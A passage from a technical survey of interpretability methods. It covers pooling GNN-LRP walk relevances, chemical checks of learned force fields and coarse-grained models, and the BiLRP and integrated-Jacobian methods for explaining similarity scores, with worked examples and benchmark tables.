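where $f_{\setminus S}$ is the output without the neurons in $S$. The table shows how well each method's scores correlate with this measure, or with its three-layer version. The first two columns are for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The others are for VGG-16, with neurons grouped by channel or by clustering.

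| Method | Digits, two layers | Digits, three layers | VGG-16, channels | VGG-16, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Sum of ordinary LRP scores | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Removing all groups at once | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Sum of activations | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

The competing methods aren't designed to measure interactions, so beating them is a low bar. The lead on clusters is also small.

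Another test used a recurrent network that reads 100 inputs, of which only the 80th determines the class. The normalised scores correctly peaked at that input, while the unnormalised ones grew extremely large towards the beginning of the sequence. But the unnormalised version used a rule that normally multiplies the total relevance by 1.5 at every step, or by about 3,300 over 20 steps. Ordinary LRP rules avoid this growth because they conserve relevance. The experiments don't include a graph network, so the practical benefit for walks through graphs is untested.

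### Pooling walks

Even a short list of walks can be hard to interpret, so most applications pool the walks into larger units. The table shows four ways of pooling the 17 walks of the three-node example.

| Pooled by | Scores | What the scores hide |
|---|---|---|
| Starting node | A 5, B 14, C 0 | Where the information went next |
| Connection used in layer 2 | B→C 3, C→B 2, and so on | What happened before that step |
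| Subgraph | A–B 12 | Which walks inside matter, and the 7 from walks that touch C |
| Set of nodes visited | A 1, B 2, A–B 9, B–C 6, A–B–C 1 | The direction and order of the steps |

Each type of score measures something different, and pooling can hide strong interactions. If one walk between two atoms has a relevance of 5 and another has −5, the pair's pooled score is 0, the same as for a pair that never interacted. Adding absolute values avoids this but loses the distinction between evidence for and against the prediction.

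Chemists often describe the energy of a molecule as a sum of n-body terms, each due to a group of $n$ atoms. Pooling all walks that visit the same set of nodes, as in the last row of the table, gives similar terms. In a network with $L$ layers, each term involves at most $L+1$ atoms.

These pooled terms can differ from the n-body terms of physics, where a pair term is the energy of two atoms together minus their separate energies. The two agree in the three-node example, where A alone gives 1, B alone gives 2 and A–B gives 12, so the pair term is 9. They can disagree when a ReLU combines several messages. Suppose a central atom in a one-layer network computes $\max(0, m_1 + m_2 - m_0)$, where $m_0$ comes from the atom itself, $m_1$ and $m_2$ come from two neighbours, and all three equal 1. The output is 1 with both neighbours and 0 with only one, so it is a pure three-body effect. LRP-0 instead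 gives 1 to each pair and −1 to the central atom, because no walk in a one-layer network includes all three atoms.

Pooling scores over groups of atoms can still reveal joint effects that single-atom scores cannot show. In a network that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations, Xiong and colleagues found that an NO₂ group and the aromatic carbon ring next to it together contributed strongly to the prediction. Experiments had already linked this combination to mutations.

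### Testing force fields against chemical principles

A force field computes the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them, and a simulation uses those forces to move the atoms. Neural networks can learn force fields from quantum-mechanical calculations. Chemists know a lot about how energies should behave, so they can check whether the walk scores make sense.

Esders, Schnake and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks*, did this for SchNet and for PaiNN, a newer network that also represents directions in space. They turned each walk's absolute relevance into a fraction of the total and computed three quantities:

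- **Interaction strength** of two atoms is the sum of these fractions over all walks that visit both, including walks that also visit other atoms.
- **Interaction range** is the largest distance between two atoms in the same walk, ignoring walks with less than a thousandth of the strongest walk's relevance.
- **Many-bodyness** is the spread of interaction strengths among pairs at the same distance, in powers of ten.

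Esders and colleagues compared the results with four principles. The first is that interactions should depend on the elements involved and on the property the network predicts. Both networks followed this principle but differed in the details. When they predicted energy, bonds between two nitrogen atoms were the strongest interaction in SchNet and the weakest in PaiNN, and the researchers couldn't say which was right.

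The second principle concerns range. The energy of a molecule is roughly the sum of the energies of its parts, while properties such as the energy of its highest occupied electron orbital depend on the whole molecule. SchNet and PaiNN both used a longer range for the orbital energies, but only SchNet also did so for the dipole moment. The SchNet result fits the earlier benchmark by Schnake and colleagues, where scoring walks instead of nodes improved SchNet's explanations only slightly for energy but clearly for the dipole moment.

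The third principle is that interactions at long distances should weaken according to a power law, such as $r^{-6}$ for the attraction between neutral molecules. Both networks violated it. This may be a real flaw, but the comparison is inexact because interaction strength is a share of relevance and includes the influence of other atoms, whereas the power law describes the energy of an isolated pair.

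The fourth principle is that the surroundings of two atoms should affect how strongly they interact. Interaction strengths varied widely between pairs of atoms the same distance apart, which Esders and colleagues count as a success. But their formula, as written, doesn't separate pairs by element, so some of the variation may come from differences between, for example, carbon–oxygen and hydrogen–hydrogen pairs.

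They also asked whether these checks reveal problems that don't show up in test errors. They trained five versions of PaiNN on a 42-atom peptide, giving the deeper networks a shorter cutoff (the distance within which atoms exchange messages directly). They ran 30 simulations with each version and counted how many became unstable.

| Layers | Cutoff | Mean energy error (kcal/mol) | Mean force error (kcal/mol/Å) | Unstable simulations |
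|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 Å | 0.10 | 0.19 | 22 of 30 |
| 2 | 7.5 Å | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0 of 30 |
| 3 | 5 Å | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0 of 30 |
| 4 | 3.75 Å | 0.22 | 0.19 | 4 of 30 |
| 5 | 3 Å | 0.33 | 0.24 | 11 of 30 |

Test error alone is a poor guide to the stability of a simulation. All the energy errors are well below 1 kcal/mol, the usual standard for chemical accuracy. The networks with one, two and four layers have almost the same force error, but their simulations failed 22, 0 and 4 times, respectively.

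Esders and colleagues conclude that networks further from the chemical principles are less stable. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only five networks and one molecule, and the researchers deliberately chose some extreme settings. Depth and cutoff also changed together, so either could have caused both the odd interactions and the failures.

### Many-body terms in liquids and a protein

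In *Peering inside the black box*, Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues (2024) applied GNN-LRP to coarse-grained models, which replace groups of atoms with single beads to speed up simulations. The removed atoms still affect the energy, so interactions among three or more beads become more important. The networks predict energy, so a negative relevance means an interaction stabilises the system.

For liquid methane and water, they represented each molecule by one bead and trained two types of three-layer network, PaiNN and SO3Net. They then pooled the walks that visited the same set of beads. The pair relevance was strongly positive at very short distances, as it should be for particles that can't overlap. It fell to zero near the cutoff, but the networks have a built-in function that forces interactions to vanish there, so this isn't evidence of learning.

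The two liquids differed at intermediate distances. In water, pairs about 3 Å apart, the distance between nearest neighbours in the liquid, stabilised the system. Methane showed at most a slight effect of this kind.

In both types of network, three-body relevance was close to zero in methane but substantial in water. The water walks also fell into two groups with opposite effects, which adding the groups together would have hidden. Walks that moved to a different bead at every step favoured angles of 50 to 60 degrees, which match molecules in the gaps of water's tetrahedral structure. Walks that stayed at a bead for at least one step mostly raised the energy, and probably correct for pair interactions that are too strong.

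Bonneau and colleagues then checked the three-body result without relevance scores, by fitting a model that allows only pair interactions. The model reproduced the structure of methane but got the angles between water molecules wrong. This is stronger evidence than a plausible-looking explanation because it directly tests whether water needs more than pair interactions.

They also studied NTL9, a protein fragment of 39 amino acids, with one bead per amino acid. In the folded state, the stabilising pairs matched the contacts in the protein's helix and sheets. This is a fairly weak check, since beads in contact are close together and relevance depends strongly on distance. The finding that valine 3 and glutamate 38 destabilise the fold despite being in contact is more specific, and it makes chemical sense because valine repels water and glutamate carries a charge.

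NTL9 can fold along two pathways, and the relevance scores distinguished them. In the intermediate state of one pathway, the sheet joining the first and second strands was less stable than in the folded protein, while the helix and the other sheet were already in place. The intermediate state of the other pathway showed the reverse. The structures confirmed that the strands of the first sheet were misaligned in the first intermediate state, and earlier simulations by other groups had found the same two pathways. The scores therefore agree with what was known about how NTL9 folds, but this doesn't show that they would be reliable for a protein whose folding nobody has studied.

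## Explaining a similarity score by pairs of features

GNN-LRP scores combinations of connections within one graph. A similarity score also depends on combinations, but each one pairs a feature of one input with a feature of the other.

A similarity model takes two inputs, $x$ and $x'$, and returns a number that is high if they are alike. The usual design runs both inputs through the same network $\phi$, which turns each into an embedding, a list of $h$ numbers. The score is the dot product of the two embeddings:

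$$y(x,x') = \langle \phi(x), \phi(x')\rangle = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x').$$

An image search, for example, can rank pictures by their similarity score with the query picture. Eberle and colleagues designed BiLRP for models of this form.

### What single-feature scores leave out

Unmodified LRP can explain such a score if $x'$ stays fixed. The score is then a weighted sum of the entries of $\phi(x)$, and LRP divides it among the features of $x$ as if it were a class score. This shows which parts of $x$ made it similar to $x'$, but not which parts of $x'$ they matched.

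Models that match different features can get the same single-feature scores. For example, $x_1x'_1 + x_2x'_2$ and $x_1x'_2 + x_2x'_1$ get the same scores when every feature equals 1. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) rejects Integrated Gradients for comparing images with captions because the score comes from interactions between the two inputs. The method can run with one input fixed, but then it scores only single features.

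### The rule for pairs of neurons

BiLRP propagates relevance to pairs of neurons, one from each input's copy of the network. At the top layer, the pair formed by the $m$-th embedding component of each input gets its term in the dot product, $\phi_m(x)\phi_m(x')$, and pairs of components with different indices get zero.

Suppose the procedure has reached some layer and given the relevance $R_{kk'}$ to neuron $k$ for $x$ and neuron $k'$ for $x'$. Write $a_j$ and $a'_{j'}$ for the activations in the layer below. As in ordinary deep Taylor decomposition, Eberle and colleagues replace the true relevance with a simple local model:

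$$\hat R_{kk'} = \max\Big(0,\sum_j a_j w_{jk}\Big)\,\max\Big(0,\sum_{j'} a'_{j'} w_{j'k'}\Big)\,c_{kk'}.$$

The constant $c_{kk'}$ makes the model equal the actual relevance at the actual activations. To find the reference point, the method shrinks the activations for both inputs until both sums reach zero, moving activations with positive weights further by a factor of $1+\gamma$.

At that point the model is zero. The first-order terms vanish too, because the derivative with respect to an activation for one input contains the other input's sum as a factor. A product of two sums has no terms above second order, so the whole relevance ends up in terms for pairs $(j,j')$. With $\rho(w) = w + \gamma\max(0,w)$, the rule is

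$$R_{jj'} = \sum_{k,k'} \frac{a_j\,\rho(w_{jk})}{\sum_i a_i\,\rho(w_{ik})}\cdot\frac{a'_{j'}\,\rho(w_{j'k'})}{\sum_{i'} a'_{i'}\,\rho(w_{i'k'})}\;R_{kk'}.$$

A pair of neurons receives relevance if both are active and together they contribute to a relevant pair in the layer above. The derivation treats $c_{kk'}$ as constant, which is the same approximation as in ordinary LRP. Eberle and colleagues argue that $c_{kk'}$ changes little near the actual input.

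### From pairs to ordinary LRP passes

Applying this rule directly is infeasible for a large network. For a 128 × 128 pixel image, the first convolutional layer of the image network VGG-16 has about a million neurons, and so about a trillion pairs of neurons.

Fortunately, each of the two fractions in the rule is an ordinary LRP-gamma share that involves only one of the inputs. Suppose the relevances in a layer have the form

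$$R_{kk'} = \sum_m R_{km}\,R'_{k'm}.$$

Inserting this into the rule and sorting the factors by input gives

$$R_{jj'} = \sum_m \Big(\sum_k \tfrac{a_j\rho(w_{jk})}{\sum_i a_i\rho(w_{ik})}R_{km}\Big)\Big(\sum_{k'} \tfrac{a'_{j'}\rho(w_{j'k'})}{\sum_{i'} a'_{i'}\rho(w_{i'k'})}R'_{k'm}\Big),$$

which has the same form again. The top layer has it as well, with $R_{km} = \phi_m(x)$ if $k=m$ and zero otherwise. The form therefore holds all the way down, and each bracket is one step of ordinary LRP. This leads to a simple procedure:

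1. Compute both embeddings.
2. For every embedding number $m$, run LRP on $\phi_m(x)$ down to the features of $x$, and on $\phi_m(x')$ down to the features of $x'$.
3. For every $m$, multiply each score in the first result by each score in the second (the outer product, written $\otimes$), and add up the $h$ tables:

$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(x,x') = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \mathrm{LRP}(\phi_m,x)\otimes \mathrm{LRP}(\phi_m,x').$$

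The result is the same as the pair rule's, so existing LRP software is enough. The method also works with max-pooling and other layers whose output scales with their input. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) notes that BiLRP is only as reliable as its LRP passes. A transformer needs its own propagation rules.

### A worked example

Let the embedding of $(a,b)$ be $(a+b,\ a-b)$, and let the inputs be $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$. The embeddings are $(3,-1)$ and $(3,1)$, and the score is $9-1=8$.

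The LRP scores for $a+b$ are $(1,2)$ for the first input and $(2,1)$ for the second. For $a-b$ they are $(1,-2)$ and $(2,-1)$. The outer products and their sum are

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\4&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-4&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows are the features of the first input, and the columns are the features of the second. Each matching pair gets 4 and every other pair gets 0, which is correct because the score expands to $2aa'+2bb'$.

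The zeros come from cancellation. On its own, $a+b$ gives its highest score, 4, to a pair that does not match at all, and the −4 from $a-b$ cancels it. Explaining only the largest embedding numbers to save time can therefore produce matches that the full model doesn't make.

Each row sums to 4, which is also the score ordinary LRP gives each feature of the first input when the second input is held fixed. Comparing the two is a good way to test code, because the row sums of BiLRP must equal the scores from a single LRP pass with the same rules.

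LRP-epsilon can give the wrong scores to pairs of features when an embedding number is near zero. If both inputs are $(1,1)$, then $a-b$ is zero for both. It adds nothing to the total score, but its outer product has 1 on the matching pairs and −1 on the others, which distinguishes the two kinds of pair. LRP-epsilon starts from a relevance of zero for $a-b$ and passes nothing on, so all four pairs get 1 instead of the correct 2, 0, 0 and 2. The total is 4 either way, so a conservation check won't reveal the error. A final linear layer doesn't need the stabiliser, because each of its neurons starts with a relevance equal to its own sum. The division therefore cancels, and the code can use the contributions $a_jw_{jk}$ directly.

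Biases reduce conservation more here than in a classifier. Suppose an input $a$ has the one-number embedding $a+1$, and the two inputs are 2 and 3. The score is $3\cdot4=12$, but the only pair of features gets a relevance of $2\cdot3=6$. The other 6 comes from the terms that involve the bias, $2\cdot1+1\cdot3+1\cdot1$. If every LRP pass recovers 90% of its embedding number, the pairs recover only $0.9\cdot0.9=81\%$ of the score.

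### Passes and memory

Explaining one similarity score takes $2h$ LRP passes, where $h$ is the number of values in each embedding, while explaining a class score takes one. At the last feature layer of VGG-16, a 128 × 128 pixel image has an embedding of $512\cdot4\cdot4 = 8{,}192$ values, so explaining one pair of images would take 16,384 passes. Eberle and colleagues reduced this to 200 by adding a layer of random weights that maps each embedding to 100 values. They found the explanations detailed enough.

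The explanation then adds up to the score of the shortened embeddings, which can differ from the original score. With suitably scaled Gaussian weights and original embeddings of length 1, the typical error in the dot product at 100 dimensions is about 0.13 for a score of 0.8 and 0.10 for a score of 0.1. This error is tolerable for similar pictures but as large as the score for dissimilar ones, so it makes sense to compare the two scores before reading the explanation.

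The passes for $x$ don't depend on $x'$, so their results can be stored and reused. With reuse and $h=100$, explaining all 499,500 pairs in a collection of 1,000 pictures takes 100,000 passes instead of 99.9 million.

Memory is the other limit. Two pictures of 128 × 128 pixels have 16,384 pixels each and 268 million pixel pairs between them, so storing a score for every pair takes about a gigabyte. That is also too many scores for a person to read. Eberle and colleagues pool the scores over patches of 8 × 8 pixels, which leaves 256 patches per picture and 65,536 pairs.

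The code never has to build the large table. The total over all pixel pairs between a patch $P$ and a patch $P'$ is

$$\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{i'\in P'} R_{ii'} = \sum_m\Big(\sum_{i\in P}R_{im}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i'\in P'}R'_{i'm}\Big),$$

so the pixels of each LRP result can be summed first and multiplied afterwards. The pooled scores are exact, but strong positive and negative pairs inside the same two patches cancel.

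### Hessian × Product and the effect of gamma

The simplest pairwise method needs no propagation rules. It multiplies two features by the second derivative of the score with respect to both, which measures how much one feature changes the other's influence:

$$R_{ii'} = x_i\,x'_{i'}\,\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i\,\partial x'_{i'}} = \sum_m \Big(x_i\frac{\partial\phi_m(x)}{\partial x_i}\Big)\Big(x'_{i'}\frac{\partial\phi_m(x')}{\partial x'_{i'}}\Big).$$

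This method is called Hessian × Product, after the matrix of second derivatives. The right-hand side matches the form of BiLRP with Gradient × Input in place of LRP. In a ReLU network without biases, BiLRP with $\gamma=0$ gives exactly these scores. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes integrated Jacobians, a method for text encoders, as the same kind of product with derivatives averaged along a path.

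Noise is a bigger problem for pairs than for single features, because the errors multiply. If each input has a neuron that receives contributions of 10 and −9.9, the pair rule with $\gamma=0$ turns a relevance of 1 into scores of 10,000, −9,900, −9,900 and 9,801. With $\gamma=0.25$ and positive activations, the largest score falls to about 23.

The derivative of a ReLU jumps from 1 to 0 when the neuron's sum crosses zero. With a positive $\gamma$, BiLRP also replaces this derivative with the ratio of the activation to the boosted sum, which falls to zero gradually. Eberle and colleagues therefore describe BiLRP as building a more robust version of the Hessian.

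### The digit-matching test

In the digit-matching test, Eberle and colleagues trained the network to copy a program that counts the matches between two six-digit sequences. Each digit was represented by a list of ten non-negative numbers, and the lists for different digits were correlated so that the task wasn't trivial. The network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and a 50-dimensional embedding, and its mean squared error was $10^{-3}$ after 10,000 training steps. The researchers then pooled each explanation into a 6 × 6 table of digit pairs and measured its cosine similarity to the table of true matches, where 1 is perfect.

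| Method | Score for a pair of features | Similarity to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | $(x_i x'_{i'})^2$ | 0.31 |
| Curvature | squared second derivative | 0.30 |
| Hessian × Product | second derivative times both features | 0.77 |
| BiLRP, $\gamma=0.09$ | rule above | 0.89 |

The first two methods seem to have found nothing. If digits are random and can match across positions, about 3.6 of the 36 pairs match, and a table that gives every pair the same score would reach about 0.3. Saliency doesn't use the model.

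The gain from 0.77 to 0.89 shows that a positive $\gamma$ helps, mainly by removing negative scores from pairs that should have none. But Eberle and colleagues had the true answers when they studied the effect of $\gamma$, and a small positive value worked best. Someone explaining a real model has to choose $\gamma$ without those answers, so 0.89 is probably close to the best case.

Some of the remaining error may not come from BiLRP. The network had to match the program only on valid digits, so its behavior between them was unconstrained, and both methods depend on that behavior.

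### Photographs, and the choice of layer

Eberle and colleagues then explained similarities between photographs, using the last feature layer of VGG-16 (their layer 31). They set $\gamma$ to 0.5 in layers 2 to 10 and reduced it in steps to 0 in layers 25 to 31. Low values in every layer produced noisy explanations with many negative scores, while high values produced explanations that were mostly positive but less specific about what matched.

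The eyes contributed to the high score for two pictures of birds, and the front parts did for two aeroplanes. Other matches were unexpected. The network paired a horse's muzzle with a sheep's head, and in a picture with a large animal, the similarity came from a small white calf instead. In two cluttered scenes, the network did not match the cats. These pictures have no ground truth, so they illustrate the method but don't validate it.

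The explanation depends heavily on which layer supplies the embedding. For faces, the similarity at layer 31 rested almost entirely on the eyes or the nose, while at layer 17 it covered much more of the face. Illustrations from early modern astronomy books showed the same narrowing. Eberle and colleagues suspected that the top layer had discarded features that these tasks need. To check, they trained linear classifiers on the activations of five layers. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy.

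| Data | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 17 | Layer 24 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (UFI), 605 people | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Faces (LFW), 61 people | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Book illustrations, 111 classes | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Layer 17 was best on all three data sets, as expected from the explanations. This is stronger evidence than the photographs because the classifiers don't use BiLRP. But the explanations did not predict the size of the loss. Accuracy on the illustrations fell by only two points between layers 17 and 31, although the explanation had narrowed on that data set too.

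If an embedding is already in use, the explanation should be computed at the layer that produces it, because an explanation from another layer, even a clearer one, describes a different similarity model.

*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) proposes to skip the backward passes for image networks whose last step averages the feature vectors of all positions. It compares these vectors before the averaging and draws the 20 pairs of positions with the highest cosine. For a dot product of averages, an exact division does exist at this level:

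$$\Big\langle \tfrac1n\sum_p v_p,\ \tfrac1n\sum_{p'}v'_{p'}\Big\rangle = \tfrac{1}{n^2}\sum_{p,p'}\langle v_p,v'_{p'}\rangle.$$

Cosines of the individual vectors don't add up to the score, though. Two very short vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1 even if they contribute almost nothing to the score. Dot products fix this and require one forward pass per picture. But the explanation stops at the last feature map, where each vector already mixes information from a large part of the picture, so it can't replace BiLRP for locating small details.

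### Cosine similarity

Many systems compare embeddings by their cosine, which is the dot product divided by the product of the embeddings' lengths. Multiplying an embedding by a positive number doesn't change the cosine, so the cosine has degree 0, and by Euler's theorem its Gradient × Input scores add up to zero. Its Hessian × Product scores for pairs of features also add up to zero.

Treating the lengths as constants in the backward pass avoids this. In the worked example both embeddings have length $\sqrt{10}$, so the cosine is $8/10=0.8$.

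| What the method explains | Each matching pair | Each other pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Cosine, lengths constant | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Cosine, derivatives through the lengths | 0.128 | −0.128 | 0 |

The last row has the right pairs at the top, so the mistake is hard to notice without adding up the scores. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in vision transformers, where a map that sums to zero can still pass a test of whether its highest score falls on the object.

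If the embedding lengths are held constant, the explanations of the cosine and the dot product differ only by a common factor. This factor doesn't affect the relative contributions within one pair of inputs, but it differs between candidates. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) writes the dot product as the cosine times both lengths, so a candidate with a long embedding can rank higher by dot product but lower by cosine. For the query embedding $(1,0)$, the candidate $(3,3)$ has a dot product of 3 and a cosine of 0.71, while $(1,0)$ has a dot product of 1 and a cosine of 1. An explanation of why one result ranked above another should therefore use the measure that produced the ranking.

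A cosine of zero is also a poor reference value in many models. According to *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026), unrelated texts often get a large positive cosine, and for the text encoder E5, 82.6% of the pairs in a standard test set reached 0.8. Embeddings from a final ReLU layer similarly contain no negative numbers, so their dot product can't fall below zero. In such models, much of the explanation may describe what any two inputs have in common.

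One remedy is to explain a difference between scores, such as the score of $x$ with $x'$ minus its score with an unrelated input $x''$. The explanation includes the relevance of each feature pair from $x$ and $x'$, and the relevance of each pair from $x$ and $x''$ with its sign reversed. Summing these values over the features of $x'$ and $x''$ shows which parts of $x$ make the two scores differ.

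### Negative pairs

A negative pair lowers the score, because on balance the two features push the embedding numbers in opposite directions. A strong positive link between two patches can mean either that both contain the same learned feature or that both reduce its value. In the worked example, $b$ and $b'$ both reduce $a-b$, and the product of two reductions is positive.

Negative scores may also be noise. The digit test has no truly negative pairs, since a mismatch adds nothing to the count, yet Hessian × Product gave some pairs negative scores. When Eberle and colleagues found a lot of negative relevance in the two scenes with cats, they took it as evidence against the similarity. They may be right, but the picture alone can't show whether the negative relevance is real or noise. Raising $\gamma$ doesn't help, because a high value suppresses real negative pairs along with the noise.

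A removal test for pairs is more informative. The interaction measure that Xiong and colleagues used for groups of neurons also works for a pair of patches, one from each input. It equals the full score, minus the two scores with one patch removed, plus the score with both removed.

In the worked example, this gives $8-4-4+4=4$ for $b$ and $b'$, and $8-4-4+0=0$ for $b$ and $a'$, the same as BiLRP. In a deep network, the test and BiLRP will differ somewhat, and the test's result depends on what replaces the removed features. The test needs two more forward passes, so it is easy to run on the few pairs that a conclusion depends on.

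### Small terms and the drawing

The usual drawing places the two inputs side by side and connects pairs of patches with lines, red for positive scores and blue for negative, with stronger colours for larger scores. It can't legibly show 65,536 lines, so Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, leave out the pairs whose scores are close to zero. This is reasonable, but the omitted pairs can together make up most of the score.

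Suppose the score is 10 and the drawing shows 20 pairs with a relevance of 0.2 each, which add up to 4. The other 65,516 pairs supply the remaining 6 with an average of only 0.00009 each, and none of them would be visible. The reader would see a few clear matches, although most of the similarity comes from something diffuse, such as a shared background.

A cut-off set as a fraction of the highest score can also mislead, because two unrelated pictures then produce as many bold lines as two nearly identical ones. Using the same cut-off for all the pictures being compared avoids this. The caption should also give the total score and the sums of the positive and negative pair scores that the drawing omits.

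## Choosing a pairwise method for text, archives and image-caption models

BiLRP needs a propagation rule for every kind of layer in the model. Its main alternative, integrated Jacobians, needs only derivatives and a reference point for each input. Both methods score pairs of features, but their scores add up to different totals. Researchers have mostly tested them on different kinds of models.

### Integrated Jacobians

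Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, derive the method for any two differentiable encoders, extending an earlier version for text. The encoders can differ, so one can read an image and the other a caption. The similarity score is

$$y(x,x') = \sum_m g_m(x)\,h_m(x').$$

The user chooses an uninformative reference point for each input, such as a black image $r$ and a caption $r'$ made only of padding. The method moves in a straight line from $r$ to $x$ and averages the derivative of each embedding number $g_m$ with respect to each feature $x_i$ along the way. These averages $J_{mi}$ form the integrated Jacobian, and they satisfy

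$$g_m(x) - g_m(r) = \sum_i (x_i - r_i)\,J_{mi}.$$

This is Integrated Gradients applied to one embedding number. The other encoder gets the same treatment, and multiplying the two results gives a score for each pair of features:

$$R_{ii'} = \sum_m (x_i - r_i)\,J_{mi}\;J'_{mi'}\,(x'_{i'} - r'_{i'}).$$

The scores add up to

$$y(x,x') - y(r,x') - y(x,r') + y(r,r').$$

This is the interaction measure from the removal test for pairs, applied to the two whole inputs. If the references are uninformative, the last three terms are close to zero and the total is close to the similarity score. Some encoders give a large positive cosine even to unrelated texts, so these terms may not be close to zero. Three more evaluations of the model are enough to check.

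A small example shows how integrated Jacobians differ from BiLRP. Suppose both encoders compute $\max(0, a-1)$ and the inputs are 2 and 3. The embeddings are 1 and 2, so the score is 2. LRP-0 gives the inputs relevances of 2 and 3, because the negative biases absorb −1 on each side, and BiLRP gives the pair $2\cdot3=6$. With references of zero, the average derivatives are $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac23$, and integrated Jacobians give the pair $(2\cdot\tfrac12)(3\cdot\tfrac23)=2$, which equals the score.

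In practice, a sum over $N$ points replaces the exact average. With 50 points, the pair's score is 2.04. With one point, the method uses only the derivative at the input and gives 6 again. This one-point version is the same as Hessian × Product when the references are zero.

Integrated Jacobians lose this advantage if the reference has an informative embedding. In the earlier bias example, where the embedding is $a+1$, an input of zero still has an embedding of 1, so integrated Jacobians recover only half of the score, as BiLRP does.

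| | BiLRP | Integrated Jacobians |
|---|---|---|
| Requires | A suitable rule for every layer | Two separate, differentiable encoders |
| Reference point | One per neuron, set by the rules | One per input, chosen by the user |
| Scores add up to | The similarity score, apart from the effects of biases and stabilisers | The similarity score minus the reference terms, apart from the error of the sum |
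| Backward passes per input, for $h$ embedding numbers | $h$ | $N \cdot h$ |

For an embedding of 512 numbers and $N=50$, integrated Jacobians take 25,600 backward passes per input, compared with 512 for BiLRP. Moeller and colleagues process the points in batches and usually stop at the second-last hidden layer instead of going back to the input. This saves much computation, but the vector at each position in that layer contains information from other positions, so a score for a word or an image patch partly reflects its surroundings.

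If you only need the scores for one phrase in a caption, summing over that phrase leaves one number $v_m$ per embedding dimension. The image side then needs only the derivative of $\sum_m v_m g_m$, which takes 50 passes instead of 25,600.

### BiLRP on text encoders

*Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) adapts BiLRP to transformers. A transformer's attention layers replace each word's vector with a weighted average of many words' vectors. Because these weights also depend on the words, Gradient × Input miscounts relevance, as it does for gates. Vasileiou and Eberle hold the attention weights constant in the backward pass, which amounts to the signal-take-all rule. As a result, a word that matters only because it redirects attention receives no relevance. They also hold the denominators of the normalisation layers constant, pass relevance unchanged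 through the activation function, and use LRP-0 everywhere else.

BiLRP was tested on a task with a known answer. BERT, a widely used text encoder, was trained to count the nouns that two sentences share, and each explanation was compared with the true matches. The average cosine similarity was 0.81 for BiLRP and 0.62 for Hessian × Product. Comparing the word vectors directly scored 0.67, but this mostly linked identical words, whether or not they were nouns.

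The lead over Hessian × Product must come from the special treatment of attention, normalisation and activation functions, because LRP-0 alone would give the same scores as Hessian × Product. Some of the remaining error may come from the network, whose predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true counts on new sentences.

In a second test, they ranked the words of real sentences by their summed pair scores and added them back in that order. The embedding approached the full sentence's embedding fastest with BiLRP's ranking, across the models and data sets. This supports BiLRP's ranking of single words, but it doesn't test whether BiLRP paired the right words.

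Vasileiou and Eberle explained the predictions for all 1,379 sentence pairs in the test set of a similarity benchmark and added up the relevance for each pair of parts of speech. For a version of BERT without similarity training, the strongest positive pairs were noun with noun, noun with verb, and noun with the marker that ends a sentence. The last pair is suspicious because the marker has no meaning of its own. This model's predictions also had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with human judgements, compared with 0.85 for SBERT, which was trained on sentence similarity. The totals aren't corrected for frequency, so nouns may rank high partly because they are common.

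### Matching captions with images

CLIP is a family of models with one encoder for images and one for text, trained to give matching images and captions a high similarity. Moeller and colleagues used integrated Jacobians to find which words these models match with which parts of an image.

One test used captions that name an object and images in which people had drawn a box around it. For each object, the test summed the scores between its name and each image patch, then checked whether the highest-scoring patch lay inside the box and what share of the positive relevance did. A separate test deleted patches in order of relevance and measured the area under the curve of similarity scores; a smaller area is better. The table shows the results for OpenAI's original CLIP model on the COCO data set.

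| Method | Top patch in box | Median share of relevance in box | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 79.0% | 72.3% | 16.3 |
| Interaction-CAM | 54.6% | 38.6% | 21.0 |
| Products of hidden vectors | 38.1% | 29.8% | 20.9 |
| InteractionLIME | 34.9% | 27.9% | 20.3 |
| Random order | – | – | 20.5 |

Interaction-CAM, the version of integrated Jacobians with one point and references of zero, did no better than chance in the deletion test. Most of the advantage of integrated Jacobians therefore seems to come from the path from a meaningful reference. InteractionLIME, which fits a simpler model to the scores of many altered inputs, ranked caption words about as well as integrated Jacobians, and slightly better on another CLIP model.

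Human-drawn boxes, like the gaze maps in the Mamba comparison, are an imperfect standard for judging explanations. Training one CLIP model further on COCO raised the share of top patches inside the box from 63% to 83% with the same explanation method. A low share can therefore mean that the model failed to find the object, even if the explanation method worked.

A more convincing test changed one object in a caption and left the image intact. On 100 hand-checked examples, the similarity score and the relevance between the object's name and its image region each fell 95.2% of the time. For automatically generated captions, the score fell in 89.1% of cases but the relevance in only 74.1%, so the explanation doesn't always reflect a change that lowers the model's score.

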